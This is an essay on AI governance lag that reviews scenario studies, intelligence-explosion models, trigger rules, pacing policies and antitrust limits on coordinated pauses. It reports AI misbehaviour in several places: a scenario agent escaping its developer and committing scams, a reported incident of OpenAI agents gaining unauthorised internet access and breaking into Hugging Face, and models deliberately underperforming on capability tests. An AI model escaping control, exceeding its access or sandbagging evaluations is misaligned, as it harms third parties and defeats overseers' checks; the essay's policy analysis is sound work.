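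Cass-Beggs and da Mota's *AI National Security Scenarios* (2026) reports on a March 2025 workshop that the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, held with the Canadian government's Privy Council Office. About 30 security officials, researchers and industry representatives considered possible worlds in 2030. Five rates of capability gain, two levels of human control and three possible numbers of leading developers give 30 combinations, of which Cass-Beggs and da Mota develop five. They name the skill of public officials among the other variables they mostly leave out.

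They also leave out scenarios in which AI roughly matches people, because they expect that stage to lead quickly to superintelligence. They may be right, but even a short stage could be a government's last chance to act on a clear warning, so leaving it out removes the period in which the timing of governance matters most.

Their policy advice also sets deadlines. If AI progress stalls, governments can retrain workers and improve defences as problems appear. If companies are approaching superintelligence, governments should bring them under democratic control before any of them becomes powerful enough to control the government. Once an uncontrolled superintelligence can outthink humanity, the two write, "it is most likely too late to stop it."

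The closest thing to a timing axis comes from Schwab (2025), in *AGI Policy Readiness by 2027*, which builds on *AI 2027* and adds the readiness of institutions as a separate dimension. Schwab describes three patterns:

- adaptive governance, in which institutions respond quickly after a crisis;
- structural inertia, in which they lag and fragment;
- bifurcated governance, in which some regions choose precaution and others choose competition.

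Schwab uses conditional probabilities to estimate the chance that policy keeps pace, an approach that suits a variable that depends on the speed of AI. In an invented example, policy has a 50% chance of keeping pace if AI advances steadily and a 10% chance if it advances fast. If fast progress is 30% likely, the overall chance is 38%. If fast progress becomes 60% likely, the overall chance falls to 26%, even though no institution has become slower.

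Of the three patterns, adaptive and inertial governance differ in speed, while bifurcated governance means that rules come early in one place and late in another. At the end of 2026 the bifurcated pattern fits best, since China and the EU have binding rules for developers of general-purpose models and the US Congress has passed none. Adaptive governance succeeds only if the crisis that prompts it leaves enough time to act. Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, thinks that durable AI governance may emerge only in response to a crisis, when doing nothing clearly hurts politicians more than coordinating. If so, adaptive governance may be the best realistic outcome at the international level.

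Scenario writers often agree that governance comes late, but their agreement is weak evidence because they are not independent. Kokotajlo, Cass-Beggs and da Mota all gave feedback on the Centre for Future Generations' scenarios, and Schwab started from Kokotajlo's. The Centre also deliberately assigned no probabilities to its stories, so the number of endings in which governance fails can't be used to estimate how likely failure is.

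### A fast law can fail where a slow treaty succeeds

The Centre's stories contain enough dates to compare the lag with the result.

| Ending | Clock starts | Response | Lag | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralised mayhem | Hackers get an unrestricted open model, December 2027 | Bans on publishing large open models, by mid-2028 | About 6 months | Too late for the models already online |
| Unstable pause | An AI agent escapes its developer, late 2027 | US–China limits on releasing stronger models, early 2029 | A little over a year | Companies and armed forces keep developing AI internally |
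| Licensed utopia | The same escape | Treaty with licences and inspections, late 2031 | About 4 years | Largely successful |

The scenario with the shortest lag ends in failure, and the one with the longest ends in success. The four-year lag in "Licensed utopia" happens to match Guest's median forecast for a US–China agreement. Four years is soon enough because researchers learn to detect deception by AI in October 2029 and find a way to stop AI systems from scheming about six months later, about a year and a half before governments sign the treaty. In "Unstable pause", the same escape leads to the same early diplomacy, but safety research falls behind and the limits on release do not hold. The Centre therefore used scientific luck to vary the length of the intervention window more than it varied the speed of governments.

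Both endings also depend on an unusually convenient warning. The escaped agent, Nova, copies itself to rented servers and makes about $140,000 from scams and small thefts before the authorities shut it down. The incident frightens leaders enough to bring them to a summit within months, but does little lasting damage. A planner who uses these scenarios should also consider a world in which the first serious incident is too technical to alarm politicians, or too harmful to recover from.

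### Four ways of being too late

**The harm is already permanent.** In "Decentralised mayhem", the fictional company OmniAI publishes a capable model with safeguards against malicious retraining. A research group breaks the safeguards without weakening the model, and criminals use copies to attack small firms and local governments. The United States, the EU and China ban such releases within about six months, faster than China regulated public chatbots after ChatGPT. As with DeepNude, a ban cannot remove the copies already in circulation. The Centre chose not to develop the case in which powerful open models spread without large-scale misuse, because misuse seemed more relevant to policy, so the failure in this story partly reflects how the Centre selected its stories.

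**The firms or states are too entrenched.** In the ending "Silicon blackmail", the European Commission enforces its digital laws aggressively in 2027, with surprise audits and higher penalties. By 2028 European businesses depend on a few American companies, which threaten to leave. The Commission refuses to give in, the companies suspend their services, and Europe struggles to keep essential systems running. In the companion ending, "The agent economy", the EU has the same AI Act and a large American company leaves, but the EU can bear the loss because a European company sells a competitive model. An earlier law would not have helped much in "Silicon blackmail", because Europe needed another supplier and building one takes years.

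MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) warn in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that a country with a temporary technological lead could make its advantage permanent, without attacking anybody, by claiming resources in space. To prevent this, an agreement on those resources would have to be in place while other countries were still strong enough to enforce it.

**The rule fits an older technology.** In "Multipolar world", the United States and China pause some military AI programmes after a crisis over Taiwan, and outside auditors check data centres and chip factories for banned work. Developers then find that they can improve a model with a small set of carefully chosen examples, which they identify by running existing models for a long time. This looks like ordinary customer use to auditors, so the monitoring becomes obsolete, much like the training-compute thresholds in current laws.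 Governments fall back on sweeping restrictions that crash the markets.

Adopting a rule earlier helps against permanent harm but, as the Collingridge dilemma suggests, can make the rule more likely to become obsolete. The Centre for Future Generations finds European lawmaking too slow, but also worries that the EU's AI Act may be premature and tie institutions to a path that AI does not follow. These criticisms are compatible if the Act is early for some risks and late for others.

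**Legislators postpone the rule before it applies.** The EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI in 2026, and Colorado postponed its 2024 AI law before replacing it. None of the Centre's ten endings depends on such a postponement, perhaps because its team stopped adding new material in April 2025, seven months before the Commission proposed the EU delay. The nearest case is in "Unstable pause", where an American president lets a company use a restricted system in a twelve-month pilot and China does the same within days. Scenario writers who assume governance has arrived once a law is signed will miss these delays.

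The remedies differ:

| Why the rule is late | Would an earlier rule help? | What else would help? |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent harm | Yes | Little, for the harm already done |
| Entrenchment | Yes, if it comes before people depend on the system | Alternative suppliers, or allies who will enforce the rule |
| Obsolescence | Not by itself, and it may hurt | Power and staff to update the rule |
| Postponement | Only if legislators keep to the date | Standards and regulators that are ready on time |

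### The case for preparing beforehand

MacAskill and Moorhouse give a general reason to expect governance to arrive late. They argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. Worldwide research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive work that AI can do grows more than 500 times as fast as the human total. Once AI can do about as much cognitive work as humans, total research effort would grow very quickly.

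"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" illustrates how faster change affects decisions by describing the century after 1925 as if it had happened ten times as fast. The Manhattan Project begins in October 1926, and the United States drops the atomic bomb on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would probably have been much riskier.

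Human judgement and official procedure would not speed up to match faster progress. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the US Food and Drug Administration held its key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the final trial results. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that one reason may have been a rule requiring at least 15 days' public notice. If progress were ten times as fast, the 39 months between the proposal of the EU AI Act and its entry into force would contain more than 32 years of progress at the normal pace.

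MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that these problems cannot all be left to a superintelligence that follows human wishes, as some people hope to do. Some of the problems will arise before it exists, and some solutions are available only before then, such as agreements to share power and reforms of slow institutions. Countries might well agree to share power while nobody knows which of them will lead, but the leading country would have much less reason to agree afterwards.

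Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, reach a similar conclusion from evidence about AI research. The 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They define an intelligence explosion as AI compressing years of its own progress into months or less. This would happen through a loop in which AI systems do more of the research and the research produces better AI systems. If AI matched expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading company's computers could do the work of millions of them.

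Part of this is already happening. Anthropic reports that the share of its research and development that AI did with only broad human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

The loop accelerates if the returns to research effort, r, are above 1, and progress fades if they are below 1. This quantity measures how strongly research effort increases the AI workforce, after allowing for good ideas getting harder to find. In the simplest version of the model, each doubling of the AI workforce takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r from 1.2 to 1.9, at which each doubling would take between 11% and 28% less time than the last. If r stayed in that range and nothing else interfered, AI progress would become ten times faster within about 18 months of full automation.

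That is less time than the 20 months California took to get from its first frontier AI bill to a signed law. If a legislature began work when AI research became fully automatic, AI could be advancing at ten times its earlier pace by the time the legislature finished. Chan and colleagues therefore argue that work on legal, institutional and physical safeguards, which "can take years to establish", needs to begin before the capabilities arrive. They expect the mismatch to be worst where protection depends on physical work. AI might speed up attack and defence equally in computer security, but a virus spreads by itself, while vaccines have to be manufactured and given to people one at a time.

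The estimates of r rest on limited data and simplified models. A shortage of computing power could also stop the loop. Nobody knows whether useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. If they do, the available data suggest that software improvements alone could not cause an explosion. Large training runs can also take three months or more, which limits how often one generation of AI can build the next.

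The advice to prepare early holds whenever the governance lag is longer than the intervention window, even without an intelligence explosion. A single irreversible release can close that window even if AI progresses steadily.

Early preparation also carries risks. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that a government could abuse badly designed powers by slowing every AI company except one it favours. Safeguards built years ahead may also not suit the technology that is eventually developed. The case is therefore strongest for preparation that is useful in many futures, such as training inspectors or collecting data on how far companies have automated their research.

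### The reply that AI spreads slowly

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case against this urgency in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between advances in AI methods, the products companies build with them, and the adoption of those products. Adoption is slow because people have to learn new skills, organisations have to change how they work, and regulators and insurers want evidence before they allow AI to take over dangerous tasks. Factories needed decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around it.

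Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, leaving time for laws to adapt. They also argue that most harm occurs when somebody uses AI for a particular purpose, and that regulators already exist for medicine, finance and transport. They therefore prefer policies that make society more resilient over attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have explained that "normal" in *AI as Normal Technology* does not mean small or predictable, and that they expect AI's effects to be large. In a joint article in late 2025, they and several *AI 2027* authors said they expected AI to remain a normal technology until somebody built a system that could do nearly everything people can. They agreed that such a system would not be normal if it arrived soon, that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad, and that governments should watch for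 one.

The remaining disagreement is mainly about whether AI can become that capable soon, and whether it could do great harm before most of the economy has adopted it. Slow adoption would not prevent harm that can occur without widespread use. Chan and colleagues point out that companies use their most advanced research systems internally first, so much automation could happen without outsiders seeing it. They also describe a 2026 incident that did not depend on wider adoption, in which roughly 1,200 internal OpenAI agents, meant to work on cybersecurity tests in isolation, coordinated with one another, gained access to the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

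Adoption may also be faster than it was for electricity. Cass-Beggs and da Mota expect a much shorter delay before AI changes the economy, even in their scenario of stalled progress, because businesses can access it through internet connections and devices they already own.

Still, the slow-adoption view has considerable support from writers who worry about speed. Chan and colleagues concede that AI might become superhuman in narrow fields such as mathematics long before it becomes superhuman in general, which would give society more time. They also accept that scientific experiments, supplies of special materials and compliance with regulation could hold back new technology even after general superhuman AI exists. The Centre for Future Generations built its "Plateau" scenario on the assumption that complex businesses take years to integrate AI.

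The dispute matters differently for each kind of lateness. Slow adoption gives governments more time before firms become entrenched, and it keeps rules on hiring or lending software suited to the technology for longer. It does little against an openly published model that helps a single terrorist group. The obstacles that slow adoption by companies also slow adoption by governments. In "The agent economy", most governments adopt AI slowly, and a regulator that cannot use modern AI may find it hard to supervise companies that do.

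### What European experts expected in 2024

Opinion surveys provide a little evidence independent of scenario writers. *Governing rapid technological change*, published in December 2025, reports a policy Delphi conducted with 29 European experts in mid-2024. In the first round, 81% thought it likely or very likely that AI would develop too fast over the next ten years for governments to keep up, leaving regulatory gaps. Only 28% thought it likely or very likely that robust instruments of global AI governance would exist by the end of the decade, while 36% were neutral and 37% considered it unlikely or very unlikely.

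The researchers invited 203 experts and 22 answered the first round, so the 81% represents about 18 people and the 28% about six. One changed answer would move either figure by four or five points. Even for a random sample of 22, the 95% confidence intervals would be roughly 61% to 93% and 13% to 48%, and this sample was not random because nine in ten of those invited did not answer.

The panel also leaned towards people who favour regulation. It included academics, policymakers and staff of think tanks and campaign groups, but only two people from industry in the first round. The questions concentrated on Europe, and the experts answered them between 16 April and 7 May 2024, before the AI Act entered into force and long before the EU postponed parts of it.

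Participants in a Delphi study normally see the group's answers and then reconsider their own. This study used its second round for new policy questions and admitted new participants, so the 81% and 28% come from initial answers that nobody had the chance to revise. The 28% is the share of experts who chose "likely" or "very likely", not a 28% probability.

Keeping up is also vaguer than arriving in time. A government can leave regulatory gaps open for ten years without passing a point of no return, or close most of them and still miss the one that matters. One respondent rejected the premise that regulation necessarily lags, calling it "an old argument and not universally true" and citing the EU's technology-neutral laws on data protection and AI.

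The experts' views on obsolescence are more useful for deciding what to do. Only about a third thought the AI Act's risk-based approach would probably remain suitable as general-purpose AI became more capable. In the second round, the researchers asked what would keep European AI rules adaptable. About 84% rated sufficient resources for enforcement as important, against 61% for a technology-neutral definition of AI. Half chose test environments where companies can try out products under a regulator's supervision, the lowest share of the six options. The ranking is based on only 18 answers, but it suggests that many of these experts consider a well-staffed regulator more important than precise legal wording.

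## Ways to shorten the lag or slow the technology

Governments can narrow the gap by acting sooner or by holding back dangerous capabilities. Most proposals for acting sooner shorten only one part of the lag. Even if an agency hears of a danger immediately, it still needs a law to act under, and even a quickly passed law needs inspectors to enforce it.

### Noticing sooner

Product launches reveal new capabilities late, so governments need reports on the AI that companies use internally. Chan and colleagues find that current mandatory reporting rules either do not adequately cover AI that a company uses for its own research or do not specify what the company must report. They propose standard indicators for governments and outside auditors, including the share of research contributions that AI produces, the pace of gains in algorithmic efficiency, and the split of research spending among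 people, experiments and AI labour. Some companies already track such figures voluntarily, so compiling them should take little extra work. Confidentiality is a larger concern, because the figures would be valuable to rivals.

Incident disclosure depends heavily on definitions. The EU AI Act obliges providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* warns that this duty depends on one definition whose scope is uncertain. Similarly, the US Congress passed a cyberattack reporting law for critical infrastructure in 2022, and four years later nobody had settled which incidents companies must report, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). A duty meant to shorten the recognition lag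 can therefore have an implementation lag of several years. Legislators could avoid some of this delay by writing concrete cases into the statute, such as an AI agent leaving its test environment without permission.

Governments can also test models before release. One proposed US framework would require an evaluation by the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). But the Institute for Security and Technology points out that CAISI could not block a release, and that a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The requirement would therefore constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to finish evaluations on time. US merger review also has a deadline, usually 30 days, but the authorities can extend it by asking the companies for more information. An AI evaluator with that power could spend longer on hard cases without delaying easy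 ones.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed more continuous oversight in September 2026, in which independent evaluators such as METR would work inside AI companies with access much like an employee's and report incidents as they happened. Anthropic has committed to this without waiting for its competitors, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. American bank supervisors and nuclear inspectors already work on site, but they have a legal right to do so. Under a voluntary arrangement, a company can end the evaluators' access. It can also redact what they publish, as Anthropic did with METR's assessment.

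*The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* recommends standardised reports on where firms deploy robots, which tasks the robots take over and how pay changes. These reports would show changes that employment statistics miss, though the paperwork might burden small firms.

### Deciding in advance

Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to greet another tree. A slow institution can still respond quickly if it decides in advance what to do. With a trigger rule, legislators agree at their usual pace on what will happen if a stated condition occurs, so no further vote is needed when it does.

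The United States has had a trigger rule for unemployment benefits since 1970. If the share of insured workers claiming benefits in a state reaches 5%, and is at least 120% of its average in the same period of the previous two years, people there can claim for up to 13 more weeks. The rule extended benefits without a new vote in Congress, but from the 1980s fewer unemployed people claimed benefits, so the rate often stayed below the trigger in a recession. Congress had to pass temporary extensions in 1991, 2002, 2008 and 2020.

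A government can also draft a statute in advance and leave the vote until an emergency. Britain had prepared a bill for an influenza pandemic and drew on it for the Coronavirus Act 2020, which became law six days after its introduction. The House of Commons took the bill, which was more than 300 pages long, through all its stages in one day, so members had little chance to examine it.

Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, quotes Anthropic's requirement that a credible pause specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". He describes a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers pause work on similar models, and work resumes once somebody has dealt with the danger. The table uses invented numbers to illustrate a statutory trigger based on this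 scheme.

| Part of the rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Condition | A model breaks into at least half of a set of secure test networks without human help |
| Who measures it | Government-accredited auditors, using networks the developer has never seen |
| When | Within 14 days of the end of training, before the company puts the model to work internally |
| What follows | The developer stops using and improving the model, and other developers must test comparable models within 14 days |
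| What ends it | The model passes a second test with new safeguards, or 90 days pass without a published decision to renew the pause |

Under such a rule, the government would need about two weeks to go from evidence to a restriction, compared with the 20 months California took to pass its frontier AI law. Passing the rule could take as long as California's law did, so legislators save time only if they finish before the capability appears.

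The condition is the weakest part. A developer might train its model to do badly on the test. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project in August 2026, suggests that auditors could probably detect this. They would train the model further on similar tasks and have AI auditors search the company's research for signs of deliberate underperformance. A model might also stay just below the threshold, as the fall in the Dow Jones index did in the 2010 flash crash. Adding a second condition based on real incidents would catch some of these cases, but only after an incident.

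Legislators can also set the aim once and let an agency write and revise the details. Existing powers let Chinese and Italian regulators act within months of ChatGPT's release. But delegation helps only if the agency's own procedures are reasonably quick, as the slow record of American workplace safety standards shows. An agency that skips consultation to save time loses its means of hearing from people who cannot afford lobbyists, and a court may strike down the rule.

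Soft law, such as guidance and voluntary codes, can fill part of the gap until binding rules take effect. The European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose models in July 2025, about three weeks before the duties it explains began to apply. Companies that follow the code can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, but signing is voluntary, and Meta refused. The code was less likely than Britain's 1931 asbestos rules to reduce pressure on legislators, because the binding duties already had a start date.

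### Building capacity first

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) recommends that governments avoid overregulating AI in the short term while they build the capacity to regulate it competently if the need becomes clear. Little money is wasted if the need never comes, since the main expense is staff who can still advise the government on AI. Building this capacity also addresses the cause of several delays in Europe, where standards were not ready and some countries had not appointed regulators.

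Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, favour sunrise clauses, which delay a law until stated conditions are met, such as having an agency that can judge the documents it asks developers to submit. This prevents a law from applying before anybody can enforce it. But opponents can block the law simply by refusing to fund the agency. A final date after which the duties apply regardless would limit this.

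International verification needs even more preparation. Chemical weapons inspectors trained before their treaty took effect, and several groups want to prepare to verify an AI treaty before one exists. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to develop the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The institute recommends that the United States use its existing AI talks with China to prepare verification measures.

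The AI Futures Project suggests choosing and vetting auditors now, settling what access they would have, and developing tools such as network taps, which monitor traffic in a data centre. Cryptographic proofs might also let a company show how it used its computers without revealing its secrets. The project thinks auditors inside companies would be enough for domestic rules, but that an agreement between rival governments would need stronger hardware checks because governments have more ways to cheat. Hidden chips outside the agreement would remain a problem.

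Preparation would also make a pause much less disruptive. If the United States and China agreed to pause tomorrow, each might have to shut down most of its AI chips for a time to reassure the other. If suitable hardware were already in place, they could stop only the training of new models and keep serving customers with existing ones.

### Keeping rules current

Fixed compute thresholds become outdated as training runs grow, so the EU and California both provided for updates. The European Commission can change the AI Act's threshold unless the European Parliament or the member states object within three months, which either can extend to six. California's SB 53 requires a state department to review the law's definitions every year and recommend changes. The legislature has to pass any changes, which is slower than the European procedure but leaves the decision with elected officials.

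A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless legislators renew it. Dickinson and Frazier favor sunset clauses because they require a rule's supporters to produce evidence that it works. The Coronavirus Act limited most of its temporary powers to two years and required a parliamentary vote every six months, though members could only keep or reject those powers as a whole.

Sunset clauses can also remove useful rules by accident. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that share information about attacks, lapsed at the end of September 2025 because Congress had not renewed it. A temporary funding law revived it that November. An AI safety rule could lapse in the same way at any stage of a crisis, because its sunset date doesn't depend on the level of danger.

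Dickinson and Frazier also recommend reviewing a law after it has been in force for some time, but warn that these reviews can become a formality. They want the statute to specify who conducts the review, what is measured and which findings lead to repeal.

### Slowing the frontier

Slowing AI development lengthens the intervention window and leaves the lag as it is. The AI Futures Project sets out four options for a government that wants to pace its leading companies:

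- **A pause.** Companies stop improving frontier models. A simple version makes them spend all their computing power on serving customers.
- **Compute minimums.** Companies spend at least 70% of their computing power on outside customers and 25% on safety research, leaving 5% for other work.
- **A lag on research models.** Companies may use AI in their own research only if the model finished training at least nine months earlier.
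- **A risk cap.** Independent assessors estimate the existential risk each company creates, and the government caps it at, for example, 1% a month.

The project would start with the pause as a stopgap, move to either the compute minimums or the lag, and eventually adopt the cap. It prefers the cap because a company would have to slow down only when it lacked good evidence of safety.

Companies could try to meet the compute minimums by passing off research that makes models more capable as safety research, and a regulator would struggle to tell the two apart. Companies would therefore have to publish the code and results of their safety work, with limited exceptions, so competitors could use any disguised capability research. Too much publication could discourage researchers from testing their ideas on a company's newest systems, so the project suggests starting the minimum at about 5% and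 adjusting the rules before raising it.

The risk cap is harder to run than a compute minimum, which applies to every company in the same way. Companies would press the assessors for lower estimates, a hostile government could use the assessors to punish a company it disliked, and bias in their judgement would be hard to prove. The 1% cap is also very high compared with American aviation rules, which allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

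The project's members think aggressive pacing should begin by the time AI can fully automate software engineering. Their median forecasts for that point run from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether to start aggressive pacing today, but all support a moderate trial.

Domestic pacing gains limited time. The project estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months, and that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped. A year is less than California's 20 months, so a domestic slowdown would help mainly with laws and safety research already under way. An international agreement could gain several years, but Guest's median forecast is that it would be signed about four years after the risk awareness moments.

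### Gan's trade-off between risk and delay

Gan uses the project's judgements to compare six pacing rules. He keeps the compute minimums, the lag and the risk cap largely unchanged and splits the pause into two versions, one that sends all computing power to customers and one that moves research computing into safety. His sixth rule takes computing power for safety research only from customers, so development continues at full speed.

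In his main scenario, AI takes 18 months to get from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at nearly every mental task. At full speed, the chance of an irreversible loss of control is 75%. A regulator promises to keep the industry-wide risk below about 5% a month, and to delay no advance by more than 12 months so that a foreign rival cannot overtake.

Both promises depend on how productive safety research is. Without any safety research, the final model would have a catastrophe rate of 2.82 a month, at which disaster would take about eleven days on average. The ceiling is a rate of 0.0492, so research has to cut the danger by a factor of 57. The minimum time this takes is

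T = ln(2.82 / 0.0492) / (0.236 × a),

where 0.236 is the most that research can reduce the logarithm of the danger in a month, and *a* is the productivity of safety research relative to Gan's central assumption. If *a* is 1, T is 17.2 months. The deadline allows 30 months, 18 at full speed plus 12 of delay. If *a* is below about 0.57, T is longer than 30 months, and no pacing rule can keep both promises.

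Gan's main policy devotes the first 12 months entirely to safety research, then follows the full-speed development path a year late. Computing power quadruples during that year, so development needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest goes to safety. The policy keeps both promises if *a* is at least 0.69. If *a* is between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan's analysis does not establish whether any rule can keep both.

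| Policy | Lowest *a* at which both promises hold | Chance of catastrophe | Value of services lost over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | None | 75% | 0% |
| 12 months of safety research, then all spare computing on safety | 0.69 | 8% if *a* is 0.69, 2% if *a* is 1 | 13% |
| 7.5 months of safety research, then spare computing split with customers | 1 | 8% | 4.1% |

The 13% figure understates how severe the interruption would be, since customers would receive no services until month 30. Under the cheaper policy, customers would still lose about half the value of services in the first two years, and the policy keeps both promises only if safety research is at least as productive as Gan's central assumption. A regulator would therefore benefit greatly from better evidence about that productivity.

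When safety research disappoints, a risk ceiling holds the risk steady and lets the delay grow. In Gan's version, the delay is 12 months if *a* is 1, 25 months if *a* is 0.5 and 52 months if *a* is 0.25. Fixed rules such as compute minimums, pauses and model lags keep to their dates whatever happens to the risk. If safety research achieved nothing, the compute minimums would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points and a research-model lag would raise it by 16.8, because dangerous models would be in use for longer.

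The results also depend on assumptions about the safety technology. Across ten versions of it, compute minimums cut the chance of catastrophe by 15 to 71 percentage points, and pauses that moved computing into safety research cut it by 21 to 68. The effect of the ceiling, which is close to the cap the AI Futures Project prefers, ranged from a 74-point cut to a 24-point increase. A regulator unsure how safety research works therefore has some reason to prefer the minimums or pauses, though they are cruder.

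In Gan's model, as in Kim's model of institutional delay, it is usually better to start a pause early. At full speed, three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months, so a government that waits for obviously dangerous models would wait too long. By about month 16, a pause with the usual level of safety research adds more risk than it removes. If stronger models make safety research three times as productive and half of what researchers learn early does not carry over to later models, the best time to start is month 9. Even then, waiting until month 9 lowers the chance of catastrophe by only three more percentage points than pausing at once.

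These figures follow from one set of judgements and are not forecasts. Gan notes that surveyed AI researchers put the risk at 5 to 10%, far below 75%. Scaling down both the danger and the ceiling leaves the productivity thresholds unchanged but would make the loss of services harder to justify. The model also assumes that companies obey the rules, that the danger ends after the takeoff period, and that computing power keeps growing whatever the regulator does.

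### Can companies lawfully slow down together?

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow frontier development, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind responded favourably the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They argue that consumers are harmed when companies agree to progress more slowly than competition would require. A longer version of the story (Huamani, 2026) says the plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own.

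Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they condemn some types outright, including agreements between competitors to limit output. A joint pause looks much like one of these. Safety may not be a defence, since in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work.

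Felstead finds that stronger commitments carry more legal risk. A company that pauses on its own has made no agreement. A formal pact to stop development could be illegal whatever its purpose. Separate contracts between each company and an auditor are more defensible, though one company's failed test would still hold back another's product. The features that make a pause credible, such as verification and penalties, also make it easier for plaintiffs to prove that an agreement exists.

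A company can pause development on its own, but the pause may not last. Holland & Knight reports that OpenAI paused some training and work on its next model after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that September.

Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations, while Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the work did not need to wait for one. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, also suspected that combining regulation with an exemption would protect the leading companies from competitors.

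Much of the disagreement over antitrust is about what the companies would do together. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* compares safety cooperation to sharing technical information about cyberattacks, which the antitrust authorities said in a 2014 policy statement was unlikely to cause problems if properly designed. Similar guidance could cover incident reports and model weaknesses. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, says the law already allows legitimate safety work. Neither such guidance nor his statement settles whether companies may coordinate release dates or the pace of development.

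Most of the antitrust experts questioned for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but thought guidance would help. One preferred guidance to a statute because agencies can amend or withdraw it more easily when technology changes. The Chamber is a business lobby and chose the experts itself, but their answers match what current and former officials have said.

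Guidance could arrive quickly. In March 2020 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission promised to answer questions about COVID-19 collaborations within seven days of receiving the necessary information. But guidance mainly affects what those two agencies do. Customers and state attorneys general could still sue, and private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses. Felstead's cleanest solution is a law requiring developers to stop at a stated capability, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy. The worked trigger above would do this, but it depends on Congress, and he sees no sign of such a law soon.

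### Sticky statutes and other objections

Dickinson and Frazier think legislators are much more likely to err by rushing than by waiting. Their general case for delay resembles Dickinson's, but they add a more specific objection to statutes. A new law changes business models and creates compliance work, and the people who depend on that work then resist repeal. Mistaken rules in a large market can also spread beyond it. California's flammability rule for furniture became in effect a national standard, and left potentially toxic flame retardants in homes across the country. Rules can create paperwork that nobody has the capacity to use. An American environmental impact statement may cost $250,000 to $2 million, yet the government has little information about the costs and benefits of the process.

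AI rules have so far been easier to change than this suggests. Colorado replaced its law, the EU postponed duties, and the US revoked an executive order. These examples are weak evidence, because rules that have not applied for long have not had time to acquire defenders. Rules for frontier AI would also directly affect fewer companies than a furniture standard. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) counts five to ten frontier developers in the United States.

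Reversible and conditional rules avoid some of these problems, though not all of them:

| Objection | Rule with a sunset clause | Trigger rule |
|---|---|---|
| The law outlives its purpose | Avoids it if legislators let the rule lapse | Avoids the cost until the trigger fires, but the condition can become outdated |
| An early mistake becomes entrenched | Limits the mistake to a fixed term | Leaves time to correct it before anyone must comply |
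| Speed leaves no time for consultation | Does not help, since any review comes afterwards | Allows consultation before the emergency |
| The agency cannot enforce it | Does not help | Does not help, since somebody has to measure the condition |
| Officials abuse their powers | Limits how long they can do so | Helps if independent auditors measure the condition |

Soft law has the opposite risk, since a voluntary code may last too long in place of a binding one. A trigger can help here too, by making the code mandatory if, for example, fewer than a set share of developers follow it by a certain date.

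Even a reversible rule can do permanent damage, for example by holding back a useful medical model. A trigger that fires too easily could do this repeatedly, and companies would come to see it as a nuisance and lobby against it.

Dickinson and Frazier accept targeted, temporary statutes for truly novel, systemic risks, with courts handling most other harms. They doubt that legislators will write these statutes well, because such laws need steady funding and a willingness to revisit decisions, while elections reward visible action. The doubt is reasonable, but it applies more to sunset clauses than to triggers, because a useful rule with a sunset clause needs another vote to survive. Once a trigger is law, it needs no further vote, provided that the legislature keeps paying the auditors.
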